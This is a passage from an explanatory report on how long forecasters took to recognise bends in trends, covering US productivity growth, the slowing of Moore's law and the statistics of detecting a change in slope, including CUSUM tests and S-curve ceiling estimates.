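Some economists had believed in a faster trend earlier, on weak evidence. Filardo examined their case in *Has the Productivity Trend Steepened in the 1990s?*, written for the Kansas City Fed in late 1995. These economists pointed to computers, strong investment and corporate downsizing, and standard statistical tests found a break at the end of 1990, with productivity growth rising from 1.0% to 1.7%. Once Filardo allowed for the usual rebound after a recession, the evidence for a break depended on the latest three quarters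 of data.

The official figures also valued output at 1987 prices. Computer prices had been falling about 14% a year, so each new computer counted for far more than buyers paid. When a new method updated the prices every year, the evidence for a break in productivity growth mostly disappeared. The change lowered the estimate of average growth for 1991 to 1994 from about 2.0% in the January 1995 figures to 1.1% in those published a year later.

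Filardo concluded that the trend had not steepened. He was right about the early 1990s, but the trend was about to steepen. He had argued that computers were too small a part of the economy to matter, calculating that faster computer purchases could add only 0.002% to productivity growth. His inputs seem to imply more. If computers are 2% of the capital stock and grow 12 points a year faster, the whole stock grows 0.24 points faster, which adds about 0.08 points to productivity growth. That is still small, but computers' share of investment had nearly doubled in four years.

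Fed officials had evidence that did not depend on the productivity data. Anderson and Kliesen's *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth* records that orders for high-tech equipment picked up in 1993 although the economy was sluggish, and that profits kept rising over the next two years. Hourly pay and profit margins were also rising while prices rose little, which is hard to reconcile with slow productivity growth. If pay rises 4% a year, prices rise 2% and margins do not shrink, output per hour must be growing by at least 2%.

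Anderson and Kliesen (2011), in *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?*, find that the Fed's policymakers first heard about the acceleration in productivity through anecdotes from businesses. The policymakers, especially the chairman, Alan Greenspan, then came to distrust the official figures, and later revisions supported their doubts. In September 1996 Greenspan persuaded his colleagues not to raise interest rates, although the economy was growing strongly. Most economists remained unconvinced for several more years. In 2000 Robert Gordon still attributed about half of the acceleration to the business cycle. Kahn and Rich date general acceptance to the recession of 2001, when productivity kept growing fairly well and the business cycle could no longer explain its growth.

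### What consumption and pay added

In *Tracking the New Economy* (2003), New York Fed economists James Kahn and Robert Rich examined productivity alongside two series that share its long-run trend, consumption and labour compensation. Pay should follow productivity in the long run, and so should consumption, since households spend partly according to the income they expect to have later. Each series also fluctuates for its own reasons, so a change that appears in all three is more likely to be a change in the trend.

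Their model splits each series, on a logarithmic scale, into parts:

series = common trend + (sensitivity × business cycle) + the series' own noise

The model uses detrended hours worked to help identify the business cycle. It assumes that trend productivity grows at one of two rates, about 2.9% or 1.3% a year, and estimates the probability of each from the data. Because the trend can switch between these rates, rather than drifting in small steps as under the λ rule, a few consistent readings are enough to move the estimate most of the way from one rate to the other.

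Kahn and Rich tested the model on the data available each August. With the August 1998 data, the probability of fast growth rose clearly, and with the August 1999 data it was almost as high as it would be in hindsight. They date the bend to 1997, so the model took one to two years to detect it, months to more than a year before the Council's jump in early 2000. In an early draft, Kahn and Rich had claimed detection within a single quarter and reported that productivity data alone were not enough to identify a change.

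This test somewhat overstates how well the model would have performed at the time. Kahn and Rich designed the model after growth had slowed and recovered, so they knew that two recurring growth rates would fit. A forecaster in 1997 had seen growth slow down but never recover. Kahn and Rich also tried adding stock prices, which should react quickly to a change in prospects, but they were so volatile that the model's estimates became less stable even in hindsight.

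### The slowdown of about 2005

The next slowdown in growth was a fairer test of the model. In the third quarter of 2005 it began to signal a possible return to slow growth, mainly because pay was rising slowly. Statisticians then revised the pay figures upwards. In November 2006, Kahn and Rich called the signal a "false alarm" and put the probability of slow growth below 5%.

In August 2007, revisions lowered productivity growth for the previous three years, and Kahn and Rich's model suddenly gave a high probability that slow growth had begun in 2004. *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (Kahn and Rich, 2011) reports that this probability fell after productivity appeared to grow more than 6% in 2009. By June 2011 it was only about 0.4, but new revisions that August raised it to 0.9.

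Kahn, Rich and a colleague write in a Cleveland Fed article that the model detected this bend within about two years. Data from each August support this, but annual snapshots miss the retraction of November 2006, and the article's chart stops in 2008, before the doubts of 2009 to 2011. People who followed the model in real time would have changed their minds several times.

Other forecasters also began to adjust. The Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2006) reported that its members had trimmed their long-run estimates. In February 2007, the members cut their ten-year productivity forecast from 2.44% to 2.20%, according to the economics blog Econbrowser (2007). With a starting point of 2.5% and two years of 1.6% growth, the λ rule gives a similar figure, 2.3%.

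The White House was still forecasting productivity growth of 2.6% a year. In its budget for fiscal 2008, the U.S. government described a "stronger trend productivity performance", although it reported that growth had slowed to 2.5% since 2003. The American Prospect, a political magazine, noticed that the Fed was less optimistic. The Fed's projections for 2008 implied productivity growth of only 1.5% to 1.75%, about the same as in the slow years before 1995, but the Fed might have expected only a temporary dip.

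The trustees of Social Security, the public pension system, had assumed productivity growth of 1.7% in 2006, as a reader of Econbrowser pointed out. That was closer to the 1.6% that followed than the professional forecasters' 2.20% or the White House's 2.6%. The trustees came closer because they had given less weight to the fast decade, not because they had detected the new bend in the trend.

The financial crisis then made the slowdown harder to date, since a deep recession could by itself explain weak growth. John Fernald of the San Francisco Fed argued that growth had slowed before the crisis, in the industries that make or heavily use information technology. DeLong had blamed the recession for most of the slowdown, but in *Potential Output and Total Factor Productivity since 2000* (2014), nine years after the bend, he wrote that he was accepting Fernald's view "slowly, hesitantly, and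 unwillingly". He hesitated partly because he could name causes for the slowdown of the 1970s, such as the oil shock, but saw no comparable event in the 2000s.

Even at the end of 2019, a model in the San Francisco Fed's *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth* gave only a 75% probability that the economy was in a period of slow growth. Professional forecasters' median forecast for annual productivity growth over the next ten years rose from 1.60% in early 2025 to 1.80% a year later, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters*.

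That increase may be an early response to another bend. Using data to the end of 2025, the San Francisco Fed estimated the probability of fast growth at 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on TFP. Its economists attribute the gap to heavy investment in AI equipment, which raises output per hour before it raises TFP. They also ran their model on data ending in 1997 and found a similar gap, just before a decade of fast growth. The Cleveland Fed recommends caution because its model has given several false signals, mostly around major turning points in the economy.

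### One bend or three

In *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), economists at the Reserve Bank of Australia found only one change in trend growth. They fitted a model of the whole economy to seven quarterly series from 1964 to 2014, including output, investment, wages and interest rates. They estimated when total factor productivity growth changed and, separately, when households and firms came to believe it had. Growth most likely fell at the end of 1970, from 0.59% to 0.33% a quarter. Beliefs most likely changed in 2008, with a 90% range from 1997 to 2011.

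In the model, the delay could last three decades because people's forecasts were not always too high. The boom of the 1990s offset the earlier disappointments, and the errors did not begin to accumulate in one direction until the early 2000s. On this account, the boom was a run of good luck that raised the level of productivity over most of a decade but left its long-run growth rate unchanged.

The published forecasts are the main evidence against such a late change in beliefs, because the Council was already forecasting 1.5% in 1979. The Australian model infers beliefs from how people spent and invested, and its main version lets them change only once, so it could not have shown economists learning about the slowdown, forgetting it and learning about it again. The statistical evidence for the single bend is also modest, with the data favouring it over no bend by odds of about five to one.

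The argument about the 1990s is harder to dismiss. Ten years of growth at 2.9% instead of 1.5% leave output per hour about 15% higher. Once growth has returned to 1.5%, a temporary rise in the growth rate is hard to distinguish from a gradual, one-time rise in the level of productivity. If the Australian economists are right, the forecasters who raised their long-run estimates in 2000 were responding to a change in trend that had not happened.

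### The three dates for each bend

| Kind of recognition | Bend around 1973 | Bend around 1995 | Bend around 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1972, Nordhaus: 1 year early | 1995–97, believers in computers: up to 2 years | 2007, Kahn and Rich's model: 2 years |
| First costly decision | None found | September 1996, the Fed holds interest rates: 1 year | None found |
| Forecast revision | 1974–79, the Council: 1 to 6 years | 2000, the Council: 5 years | 2007, the Survey's first large cut: 2 years |

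The lags in recognizing the second bend are two years shorter if it is dated to 1997, as Kahn and Rich date it. The warning for 2005 is the weakest entry, because the model estimated a probability but did not identify a cause, and the Survey's 2007 cut was only about a quarter of the eventual change. Manufacturers who ordered high-tech equipment in 1993 also had money at stake, but they were betting on particular machines rather than the national trend, and their purchases helped cause the acceleration.

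## Moore's law and the predictions of its end

Computers became cheap enough to help lift US productivity in the 1990s because chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip. Engineers had been predicting the end of that trend since at least 1977, but for about 35 years it continued past the dates they gave. After that, people in the industry disagreed for years about whether it had slowed, although it had.

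### Moore's two forecasts and the three claims

In 1965 *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a founder of Intel, to forecast the next ten years of the chip business. Moore (1995) explained his method in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*. Putting more components (transistors, resistors, diodes or capacitors) on one chip makes each cheaper, until defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component climbs again. That cost was lowest at about ten components per chip in 1962 and several tens in 1965. Moore plotted the number of components on the most complex chips, saw that it had doubled every year, and extended the line to about 65,000 in 1975. The roboticist Rodney Brooks counts only four real data points behind that line, from 8 components in 1962 to 64 in 1965.

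Intel's most advanced memory chip of 1975 had 32,000 components, half the forecast. That year Moore split the yearly growth into its sources, which Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) gives as

2.0 = 1.25 (smaller features) × 1.20 (larger chips) × 1.33 (cleverer layouts)

The 1975 chip used a new design, the charge-coupled device, which left almost no space to save, so the gains from better layout were about to run out. Without those gains, the number of components per chip would grow 1.5 times a year, and Moore forecast a doubling about every two years. He was right about the slowdown and its cause, but he expected it about five years later than it came because he knew Intel was preparing larger chips of the same design. Radiation from packaging materials corrupted the data in those chips, Intel never sold them, and growth slowed at once. Moore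 later blamed his timing error on "too much visibility" into the near future.

People now use "Moore's law" for at least three claims. One is that the number of transistors per unit of area doubles every two years. Another is that transistors keep getting cheaper, where

cost per transistor = cost of processing an area of silicon / transistors on that area

For decades, the cost of processing a given area of silicon hardly changed. According to Semiconductor Digest, a lithography machine, which prints the circuit pattern, cost about 20 times as much in 2003 as in 1980 but processed about 20 times as much silicon an hour. Doubling the density therefore roughly halved the cost per transistor. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* put the average fall in that cost at about 25% a year. The third claim is that chips get faster. The popular version, a doubling every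 18 months, came from Moore's colleague Dave House, according to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*.

### Why the dates kept passing

Most early predictions concerned light. Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask, and light cannot print features much smaller than its wavelength. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced how experts turned this into a limit. The formula is

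smallest feature = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the light-sensitive coating and the manufacturing process. In 1977 experts thought the wavelength could fall to 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), and they assumed that k was 1 and that the largest usable numerical aperture was 0.167. These values gave a limit of 1.44 microns, and the experts expected X-rays or electron beams to replace light during the 1980s.

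The aperture figure came from a second formula, and it reflected a factory's margin for error as well as a physical limit. An image stays sharp over a depth of 0.5 × wavelength / aperture². Chipmakers wanted that depth to be three times the feature size, which requires an aperture of at most 0.5 / 3 = 0.167. They later learned to work with a depth equal to the feature size, which allows an aperture of up to 0.5.

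| Assumptions | Wavelength (microns) | Aperture | k | Smallest feature (microns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 forecast | 0.24 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| Larger lenses | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Better coatings and process control | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Best machines before 2019 | 0.193 | 1.35 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The method in the last row requires a film of water between the lens and the silicon. Chipmakers then made even smaller features by printing one layer in several passes. Extreme ultraviolet light, the intended replacement, entered mass production in 2019, more than a decade later than the industry first planned. IBM had spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, which never became the industry's main method.

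Moore himself was wrong about the limits more than once. In 1995 he doubted that conventional optics could go beyond 0.18 microns, a size he expected around 2001, and admitted that "some of us" had said the same about one micron. The industry reached 0.13 microns in 2001. The January 1996 cover of *Scientific American* carried the question of whether the end was in sight, and Pountain (1996), in *Idealog 18*, remarked that journalists had been writing that story about once a year. Other predictions were based on cost or physical limits. *Why Quantum Information Processing* (2003) warned that a chip factory might cost $40 billion by 2010, and that extrapolating past 2020 would make no sense because electrons are indivisible. A leading factory cost about $14 billion in 2015, and chipmakers introduced two further generations after 2020.

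### The red brick wall

The industry roadmap, whose clock-speed forecasts were far off, also contained the best-known warning about Moore's law, the "red brick wall" of requirements marked in red. Its editors wrote in the 1999 edition that the wall could block further scaling by 2005, and in 2001 they changed this to "as early as 2003".

The predicted end moved closer in those two years because chipmakers were progressing faster than planned, not because the obstacles had grown worse. The obstacles were expected at 100 nanometres (0.1 microns). Semiconductor Digest reported that chipmakers had reached 130 nanometres a year early and expected to reach 100 two years early.

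Two of the main obstacles concerned the transistor's gate, and engineers found a way around each:

| Obstacle | Workaround | When the 2001 roadmap expected to need it | Intel's first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insulator under the gate becomes so thin that current leaks through | A thicker layer of a hafnium compound that has the same electrical effect | About 2005 | 2007 |
| A short gate cannot fully switch off the current beneath it | The FinFET, with the gate wrapped around three sides of a raised fin | About 2007 | 2012 |

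Both arrived late, and transistors kept shrinking in the meantime. Chipmakers stretched the silicon crystal so that current flowed more easily, and they stopped thinning the insulator for a while. Researchers had been developing both workarounds since the 1990s. *The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors* (McLellan, 2017) reports a talk by Paolo Gargini, the Intel engineer who chaired the roadmap. He argued that such ideas take about ten years to get from research to the factory, and that money cannot shorten this time much.

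The 2001 editors had cautioned that a red mark could mean either that engineers would probably reach the target somehow or that they never would. Kahng defined it more practically in 2002 as something requiring billions of dollars in research. The wall was a false alarm about transistor counts but an accurate warning about simple shrinking, whose end Gargini also dates to 2003, about when clock speeds stalled. The roadmap's forecasts were very poor for speed but good for size. The 2001 edition projected memory-chip features of 22 nanometres for 2016, and Samsung was producing 18-nanometre memory that year.

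### The slowdown of the 2010s

Intel had been introducing a new generation of transistors about every two years. bjwbell (2015), in *end of moores law*, lists the launch dates up to 14 nanometres and the date then planned for 10:

| Generation | Launch | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 65 nm | March 2006 | |
| 45 nm | November 2007 | 20 |
| 32 nm | January 2010 | 26 |
| 22 nm | April 2012 | 27 |
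| 14 nm | October 2014 | 30 |
| 10 nm, as planned in 2015 | June 2017 | 32 |
| 10 nm, in volume | September 2019 | 59 |

Each interval between generations was longer than the last, but an observer in 2012 had only three intervals to judge from. That October Mike Mayberry, an Intel vice president, told reporters there was "no end in sight" to the changes in technology that had kept the trend going, according to Scientific American's *Moore's Law*. In July 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said the interval was now "closer to two and a half years than two". Intel dated the start of the slowdown to its 22-nanometre generation, which it had launched six months before Mayberry spoke.

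Industry insiders were split by 2015. In February of that year, *Moore's Law Chips Confidence* (Kelly, 2015) described a survey of chip executives. A quarter expected the benefits of Moore's law to continue for the foreseeable future, more than half expected the law to stop applying at some size below 22 nanometres, and 16% said it was already over. In 2017 Gargini still held that the law had continued unabated, and that people blamed it for a stall in computer speeds that had a different cause.

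His view was reasonable, because Intel was no longer the only leading chipmaker. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, quoted 1.8 times as many logic transistors per unit area for its 5-nanometre generation in 2020 as for the one two years earlier, which is a doubling every 2.4 years. Its 3-nanometre generation in late 2022 raised density by another factor of 1.7, a doubling every 3.4 years. For the 2-nanometre generation of late 2025, TSMC quotes an increase of only about 15%. That figure somewhat exaggerates the slowdown because it covers a mix of circuits that includes memory cells, which hardly shrink any more. Still, the trend in the best density available from any manufacturer seems to have bent closer to 2022 than to 2012.

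Robert Colwell's prediction of when Moore's law would end now looks very good. In August 2013 Colwell, a director at DARPA, the US military's research agency, picked 2020 as the earliest date and said he could be talked into 2022 (Merritt (2013), *Moore's Law Dead by 2022, Expert Says*). He expected the end to come at 7 nanometres, which was too early, and transistors have kept shrinking slowly since.

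### Whether transistors stopped getting cheaper

In 1995, Moore worried that cost would determine how fast chip technology advanced. A typical piece of factory equipment had cost about $12,000 when he helped found Intel in 1968 and was heading toward $12 million, and he saw little room left to offset the increase with better yields.

Transistors get cheaper as long as density grows faster than the cost of processing a given area. Intel's cost per area rose about 15% a generation for some years, then 30% to 35% a generation after 22 nanometres. If density doubles, a 15% rise in cost per area still cuts the cost of a transistor by 42%, and a 33% rise cuts it by a third. On these figures transistors kept getting cheaper, but a fall of a third over a generation of two and a half years is 15% a year, well below the earlier rate of 25%.

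Companies that bought their chips from contract manufacturers fared worse. According to slides leaked in early 2012, Nvidia had told its suppliers that transistors would be hardly any cheaper at 20 nanometres than at 28. The post by bjwbell places the end of the cost decline one generation earlier, between 40 and 28 nanometres, and attributes it to the need to print some layers twice, though double printing became common only at 20. In 2023 Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, presented estimates that the cost of a transistor had been flat since 28 nanometres.

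Economists have mostly argued about prices, which are easier to observe than costs. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel found that processor prices, adjusted for quality, were still falling fast up to 2013, and that official statistics did not show this because Intel had stopped cutting the list prices of older chips. In 2018, Kenneth Flamm reviewed evidence on prices and costs and concluded that the decline had slowed. The two findings mostly cover different years, and both concern the value of a whole chip, which can improve while the cost of each transistor stays the same.

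### The dates of recognition and the position in 2026

| Kind of recognition | Transistors per area (bend around 2012 at Intel) | Cost per transistor (bend around 2012) |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 2013, Colwell: 1 year | 2012, Nvidia's slides: less than a year |
| First costly decision | 2016, Intel gives up its two-year cycle: 4 years | 2018, GlobalFoundries abandons its 7 nm generation: 6 years |
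| Forecast revision | 2016, the industry roadmap: 4 years | 2016, the industry roadmap: 4 years |

If the bend in density is dated to 2022, every entry in that column is at least six years early. The revision is clear whichever date is used. In February 2016, domain-b's *Limit to smallness spells obit for Moore's law* (2016) reported that the next roadmap would be the first without Moore's law as its central assumption. The roadmap's 2015 edition, published in 2016, predicted that by 2021 manufacturers would find it uneconomic to shrink transistors further and would stack them vertically instead, according to Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016).

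*Eurolab-4-HPC Long-Term Vision on High-Performance Computing* (2018) reproduces the schedule from that edition, which puts a "2/1.5" nanometre generation in 2030. TSMC was making chips it called "2 nm" five years earlier. These names no longer correspond to any dimension of the transistor, so anyone who tracked progress by them would have seen it speed up just as density stalled.

Performance was the first trend to slow. John Hennessy and David Patterson, two leading processor designers, calculated that the speed of a single processor core grew 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% a year until 2011 and 7% a year until 2018, so the time it took to double rose from under two years to ten. Transistor density is still rising in 2026, but slowly, and there is little sign that transistors are getting cheaper. The number of transistors in a product has kept growing quickly because manufacturers join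 several chips in one package. Nvidia's main AI processor went from 80 billion transistors in 2022 to 208 billion in 2024 by combining two chips.

### What a physical limit says about dates

Kumar's *Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law* (2015) shows that a correct physical limit can be a poor guide to when a trend will end. Processing one bit at room temperature takes at least 0.017 electronvolts, and quantum mechanics then implies a smallest feature of about 1.5 nanometres, or 470 billion devices per square millimetre. The densest chips of 2015 had roughly 40 million per square millimetre, which left between 13 and 14 doublings. Chips would reach the limit in 2042 if each doubling took two years, and in 2055 if each took three. Kumar estimated 30 to 40 years. But a chip at that limit would give off 3.7 megawatts per square centimetre, about 600 times as much as the same area of the Sun's surface,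 so heat would stop chipmakers much earlier. How much earlier depends on cooling, design and budgets, which the physical limit does not take into account.

The lithography experts of 1977 made the same mistake with a nearer limit. Their formula is still correct, but they treated three of its numbers as fixed when engineers could change them. A limit can accurately predict when a trend will end if nobody finds a way to change the numbers. The power limit on clock speeds was one such case, because nobody found a substitute for lowering the voltage.

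Acting on a false alarm can also be expensive. Dennard wrote to Nickel in 2013, "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game." His example was Texas Instruments, which he said had quit much too early when it decided in 2007 to stop developing its own most advanced manufacturing processes. Intel's slowdown had already begun when Dennard wrote this. The long record of failed predictions was a good reason to doubt any particular date for the end of Moore's law, but weak evidence that the trend would last.

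## How much data it takes to detect a bend

Intel's transistor generations slipped by a few months at a time, so an outsider in 2012 could hardly tell a slowdown from an ordinary delay. Such noise causes part of every recognition lag, and observers can't avoid that part without evidence from outside the series. How long that part lasts depends on the size of the bend, the amount of scatter in the data and how the scatter behaves.

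### Two minimum detection times

Suppose a forecaster measures a quantity in doublings and knows its old trend exactly, as well as the date the trend bent. The growth rate changed by δ doublings a year. The forecaster estimates δ from the data since the bend and counts the bend as detected if the estimate is more than z standard errors from zero. The standard error is the typical size of the error that noise causes in the estimate. If the trend had not bent, noise alone would put the estimate more than two standard errors from zero about 5% of the time, and more than three about 0.3% of the time.

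In some series each point misses the trend line by its own random amount, typically σ, and the next point starts afresh. With n points a year, the detection time T follows in four steps:

1. The forecaster draws the best line from the bend through the nT new points.
2. Later points fix the slope better because they lie further from the bend. The standard error of the slope is σ / √(sum of t²), where t is each point's time since the bend.
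3. If the points are evenly spaced, t² averages T²/3, so the sum is about nT³/3.
4. Setting δ equal to z standard errors and solving for T gives

T = (3z²σ² / (nδ²))^(1/3)

Other series behave like the random walk with drift that Farmer and Lafond used for technology costs, in which the effect of each year's shock lasts. Here σ is the typical yearly shock. The average of T yearly growth rates has a standard error of σ/√T, and setting δ equal to z of these gives

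T = z²σ² / δ²

A bend half as large takes 1.6 times as long to detect if the measurements scatter independently around the trend, and four times as long if the quantity follows a random walk. With independent scatter, measuring eight times as often halves the wait. With a random walk, measuring more often does not help, because the estimated rate depends only on where the quantity started and ended. Quarterly productivity figures therefore reveal a bend hardly any sooner than yearly ones.

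The following examples use both formulas. An asterisk marks an assumed value.

| Bend | δ | σ | Points a year | z | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity (random walk) | 1.4 points a year | about the same as δ | no effect | 2 | 4 years |
| US productivity (random walk) | 1.4 points a year | about the same as δ | no effect | 3 | 9 years |
| Aircraft speed record stops rising | 0.1 doublings a year | 0.15 doublings* | 0.5* | 3 | 5 years |
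| Doubling time falls from 7 months to 4 | 1.29 doublings a year | 0.6 doublings* | 6* | 3 | 1 year |

The productivity rows use Edge and colleagues' finding that the yearly scatter is about as large as the shifts. The aircraft figure puts detection in 1970, about when the gap between records first became unusual. Someone who took the slow growth of 1934 to 1955, about 3% a year, as normal would have needed almost nine years to detect the change. The last row is a hypothetical acceleration of the kind people look for when they fit curves to AI benchmarks. A scatter of 0.6 doublings means that a typical point misses the line by a factor of 1.5, but the trend moves so fast that a year is enough to detect the change.

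The choice between the formulas can decide whether a stall counts as a bend. Solar module prices had been falling about 10% a year when they stalled for four years from 2004. If σ is 15% and z is 2, a stall is detectable after 3 years with independent scatter, so this one would count as a bend. If prices instead follow a random walk, detection takes 9 years, so the stall was far too short to establish a bend. Farmer and Lafond's tests favour the random walk for costs.

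UK consumer prices provide a test of the independent-scatter formula. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025), in *Forecasting UK Inflation over 2021–2024*, found that monthly prices scattered around their trend by only 0.2%, and that the trend steepened by about 0.28 points a month from August 2021. For z = 3, the formula gives a detection time of 2.4 months. In their reconstruction, forecasts from the old trend failed badly in October and again in November, and a new line fitted from then on. However, they were working in hindsight, and their model already needed ten earlier shifts since 2010 to make the scatter so small. The signal they look for is also useful for other trends, because a bend causes misses that grow and stay on the same side, while a mistaken figure causes one bad forecast and a jump causes a steady gap.

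### Why real observers need longer

Both formulas give minimums, since no observer knows the old trend or the date of the bend exactly. They also give only even odds of detection, because when the true change equals two standard errors, the estimate falls short of two about half the time. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998), a study of ozone and ultraviolet records, therefore used 3.3 standard errors instead of 2 to get a 90% chance of detection. For productivity, this raises the minimum from 4 years to 11.

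The scatter in successive points is also rarely independent. An unusually warm month, for example, tends to follow another one. If the correlation between successive points is 0.5, the wait to detect a trend is about 44% longer. In an example by Weatherhead and colleagues, with monthly scatter of 10% and a trend of 5% a decade, that correlation lengthens the wait from 16 years to 23. A sudden change of level, for instance when a station replaces an instrument, can add another 50% or more. The length of the wait is also uncertain. For one ozone record, Weatherhead and colleagues estimated 13.6 years, but with only two years of data for estimating the correlation, the plausible range would have been 9 to 20 years.

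An observer must also estimate the old rate from a limited record. With 25 years of productivity data before the bend, the wait to detect it at three standard errors rises from 9 years to 14. With 9 years or fewer, no amount of new data would be enough, because the old rate would remain too uncertain. The evidence can be weak even in hindsight. Edge and colleagues tested productivity growth from 1948 to 2003 for a single break at an unknown date. For nonfarm business, data with no break would have produced a result as strong about 10% of the time, partly because growth first fell and then recovered, which a test for one break handles badly.

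Climate scientists also have difficulty detecting changes in the rate of global warming. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) searched four temperature records for a change in the warming rate since the 1970s. According to UC Santa Cruz (2024), Beaulieu's university, a change in 2012 would have had to raise the rate by at least 55% to be detectable by 2024. A rise of about 35% in 2010 would become detectable only around 2035. A change about a third smaller thus takes about twice as long to detect, which is between the 1.35 times expected with independent scatter and the 2.5 times expected with a random walk.

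Observers can sometimes detect a bend sooner by removing noise from the data they already have. According to Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015 study says*, Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf used the same statistical method as Beaulieu but first removed natural influences on temperature, and they found a significant acceleration in warming. Halving the scatter shortens the wait by 37% if the scatter is independent and by 75% if it follows a random walk.

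### The cost of looking repeatedly

The 5% chance of a false alarm at two standard errors applies to a single test. If a forecaster repeats the test as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19% after ten equally spaced tests of an unchanged trend. A forecaster who never stops testing is certain to announce a bend eventually. Similarly, a forecaster who tests fifty unchanged trends once each should expect two or three false alarms.

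In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a test designed for continuous watching, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + evidence in the latest figure)

The forecaster keeps a running total of the evidence that the trend has bent. Each year's figure changes the total by the logarithm of how much likelier that figure is under the new rate than under the old one. Suppose the forecaster is watching for a fall in productivity growth from 3% to 1.5% a year, and yearly growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A year of 1.5% growth then adds 0.5 to the total, a year of 3% subtracts 0.5, and a year of zero growth adds 1.5. The total cannot go below zero, so good years before the bend do not offset the bad years after it. The forecaster announces a bend when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

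*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the choice of threshold with simulated data whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. With a threshold of 2, the test detected the change 60 observations later. This was lucky, since the average delay at that threshold is about 250 observations if the test's running total is zero when the change occurs. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but it produced a false alarm at observation 112.

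Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proved that Page's test is close to the best possible. As false alarms become rarer, no other rule can have a worst-case delay that is shorter by more than a vanishing proportion. If γ is the average time between false alarms, the delay for a random walk is about

2σ² ln γ / δ²

This is the random-walk formula again, with 2 ln γ in place of z². The logarithm makes caution fairly cheap, as the figures for productivity show:

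| Average time between false alarms | Delay by the formula | Closer calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 6.0 years | 3.4 years |
| 100 years | 9.2 years | 6.1 years |
| 1,000 years | 13.8 years | 10.5 years |

The formula becomes accurate as false alarms become very rare. At higher false-alarm rates it overstates the delay, so the last column gives corrected values. Reducing false alarms from one a century to one every thousand years adds about four and a half years of delay.

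With independent scatter, reducing false alarms adds even less delay. In *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015) adapted the method to detect changes of slope, for uses such as spotting wear in aircraft engines. The delay grows with the cube root of the threshold, so a forecaster who uses z = 3 can make false alarms ten times rarer by waiting only about 15% longer. They also found that the delay falls when several series bend together, and that eight equally noisy series halve it. Kahn and Rich also combined series when they added pay and consumption data to productivity data.

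Cao and colleagues warn against looking for a bend in the changes between successive readings instead of in the readings themselves. Using the changes turns a bend into a simple shift in the average, but it also doubles the variance of independent noise, and in their engine data it made an obvious bend almost invisible. People who track a technology by its yearly growth rate may lose information in the same way.

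### Why early data do not reveal a ceiling

An S-curve has no single date at which it bends, and its early shape contains very little information about its ceiling. On a logistic curve, a quantity at 5% of its ceiling is only 5% below where pure exponential growth would have taken it. If the figures scatter by 10%, that shortfall is half the typical error of one point. If the ceiling were ten times higher, the shortfall would be 0.5%, and no realistic data set could distinguish the two ceilings.

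Wagenvoort (2026), in his Oxford doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, tested how accurately fitted S-curves estimate the ceiling at different stages of growth. He simulated 10,000 curves for each stage, with 50 yearly points and scatter of about 10%. When the data stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, the median fitted ceiling was about 0.4 times the true one, and half of the fits lay between 0.2 and 0.55. This bias disappeared only after the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve. Fitting the raw figures directly by non-linear least squares gave a better median, 0.7, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling.

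Estimates of the growth rate were nearly unbiased throughout, because every stretch of data shows the slope. The ceiling shows up only as a slight curvature, and a fit can make up for a ceiling that is too low by shifting the curve's timing. The fitted curves therefore matched the early data well, but they typically put the midpoint seven years ahead instead of ten and fell below the true curve once it passed about 20% of its ceiling. A forecaster who relies on such fits will predict slowdowns too early, while most of the growth is still ahead.

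Wagenvoort also designed a correction, which simulates curves with the estimated growth rate and noise, measures how far their fitted ceilings fall below the true ones, and scales up the original estimate accordingly. It works well in simulations when the noise is small and has the assumed form, but solar data are about five times as noisy as his main simulations. So far, his solar forecast seems too low without the correction and too high with it. The corrected curve reached 9,035 GW of capacity in 2030. The world had 2,393 GW at the end of 2025, so it would have to install over 1,300 GW a year, more than twice the rate expected for 2026.

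A better approach is to learn from technologies that have finished growing. Wagenvoort, Joel Dyer, François Lafond and J. Doyne Farmer collected 1,362 growth series and kept 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. After rescaling for size and speed, one curve explained 93% of the variation among them. Its percentage growth rate is

initial rate × (1 − (fraction of the ceiling reached)^(2/3))

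At 5% of the ceiling, the growth rate on this curve has already fallen by 14%, compared with 5% on the logistic, so a typical technology gives a little more warning than the textbook S-curve. Forecasts made at that point were typically within a factor of two, even decades ahead, though they also used the growth rates and noise of the other technologies. The set includes only technologies that reached at least 80% of their ceiling, so a forecaster using it assumes that a young technology will mature too. The method also leaves ceilings very uncertain. For solar power in 2050, its 90% range runs from 13,000 to 470,000 terawatt-hours a year, a factor of 36.

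### Trends that speed up gradually

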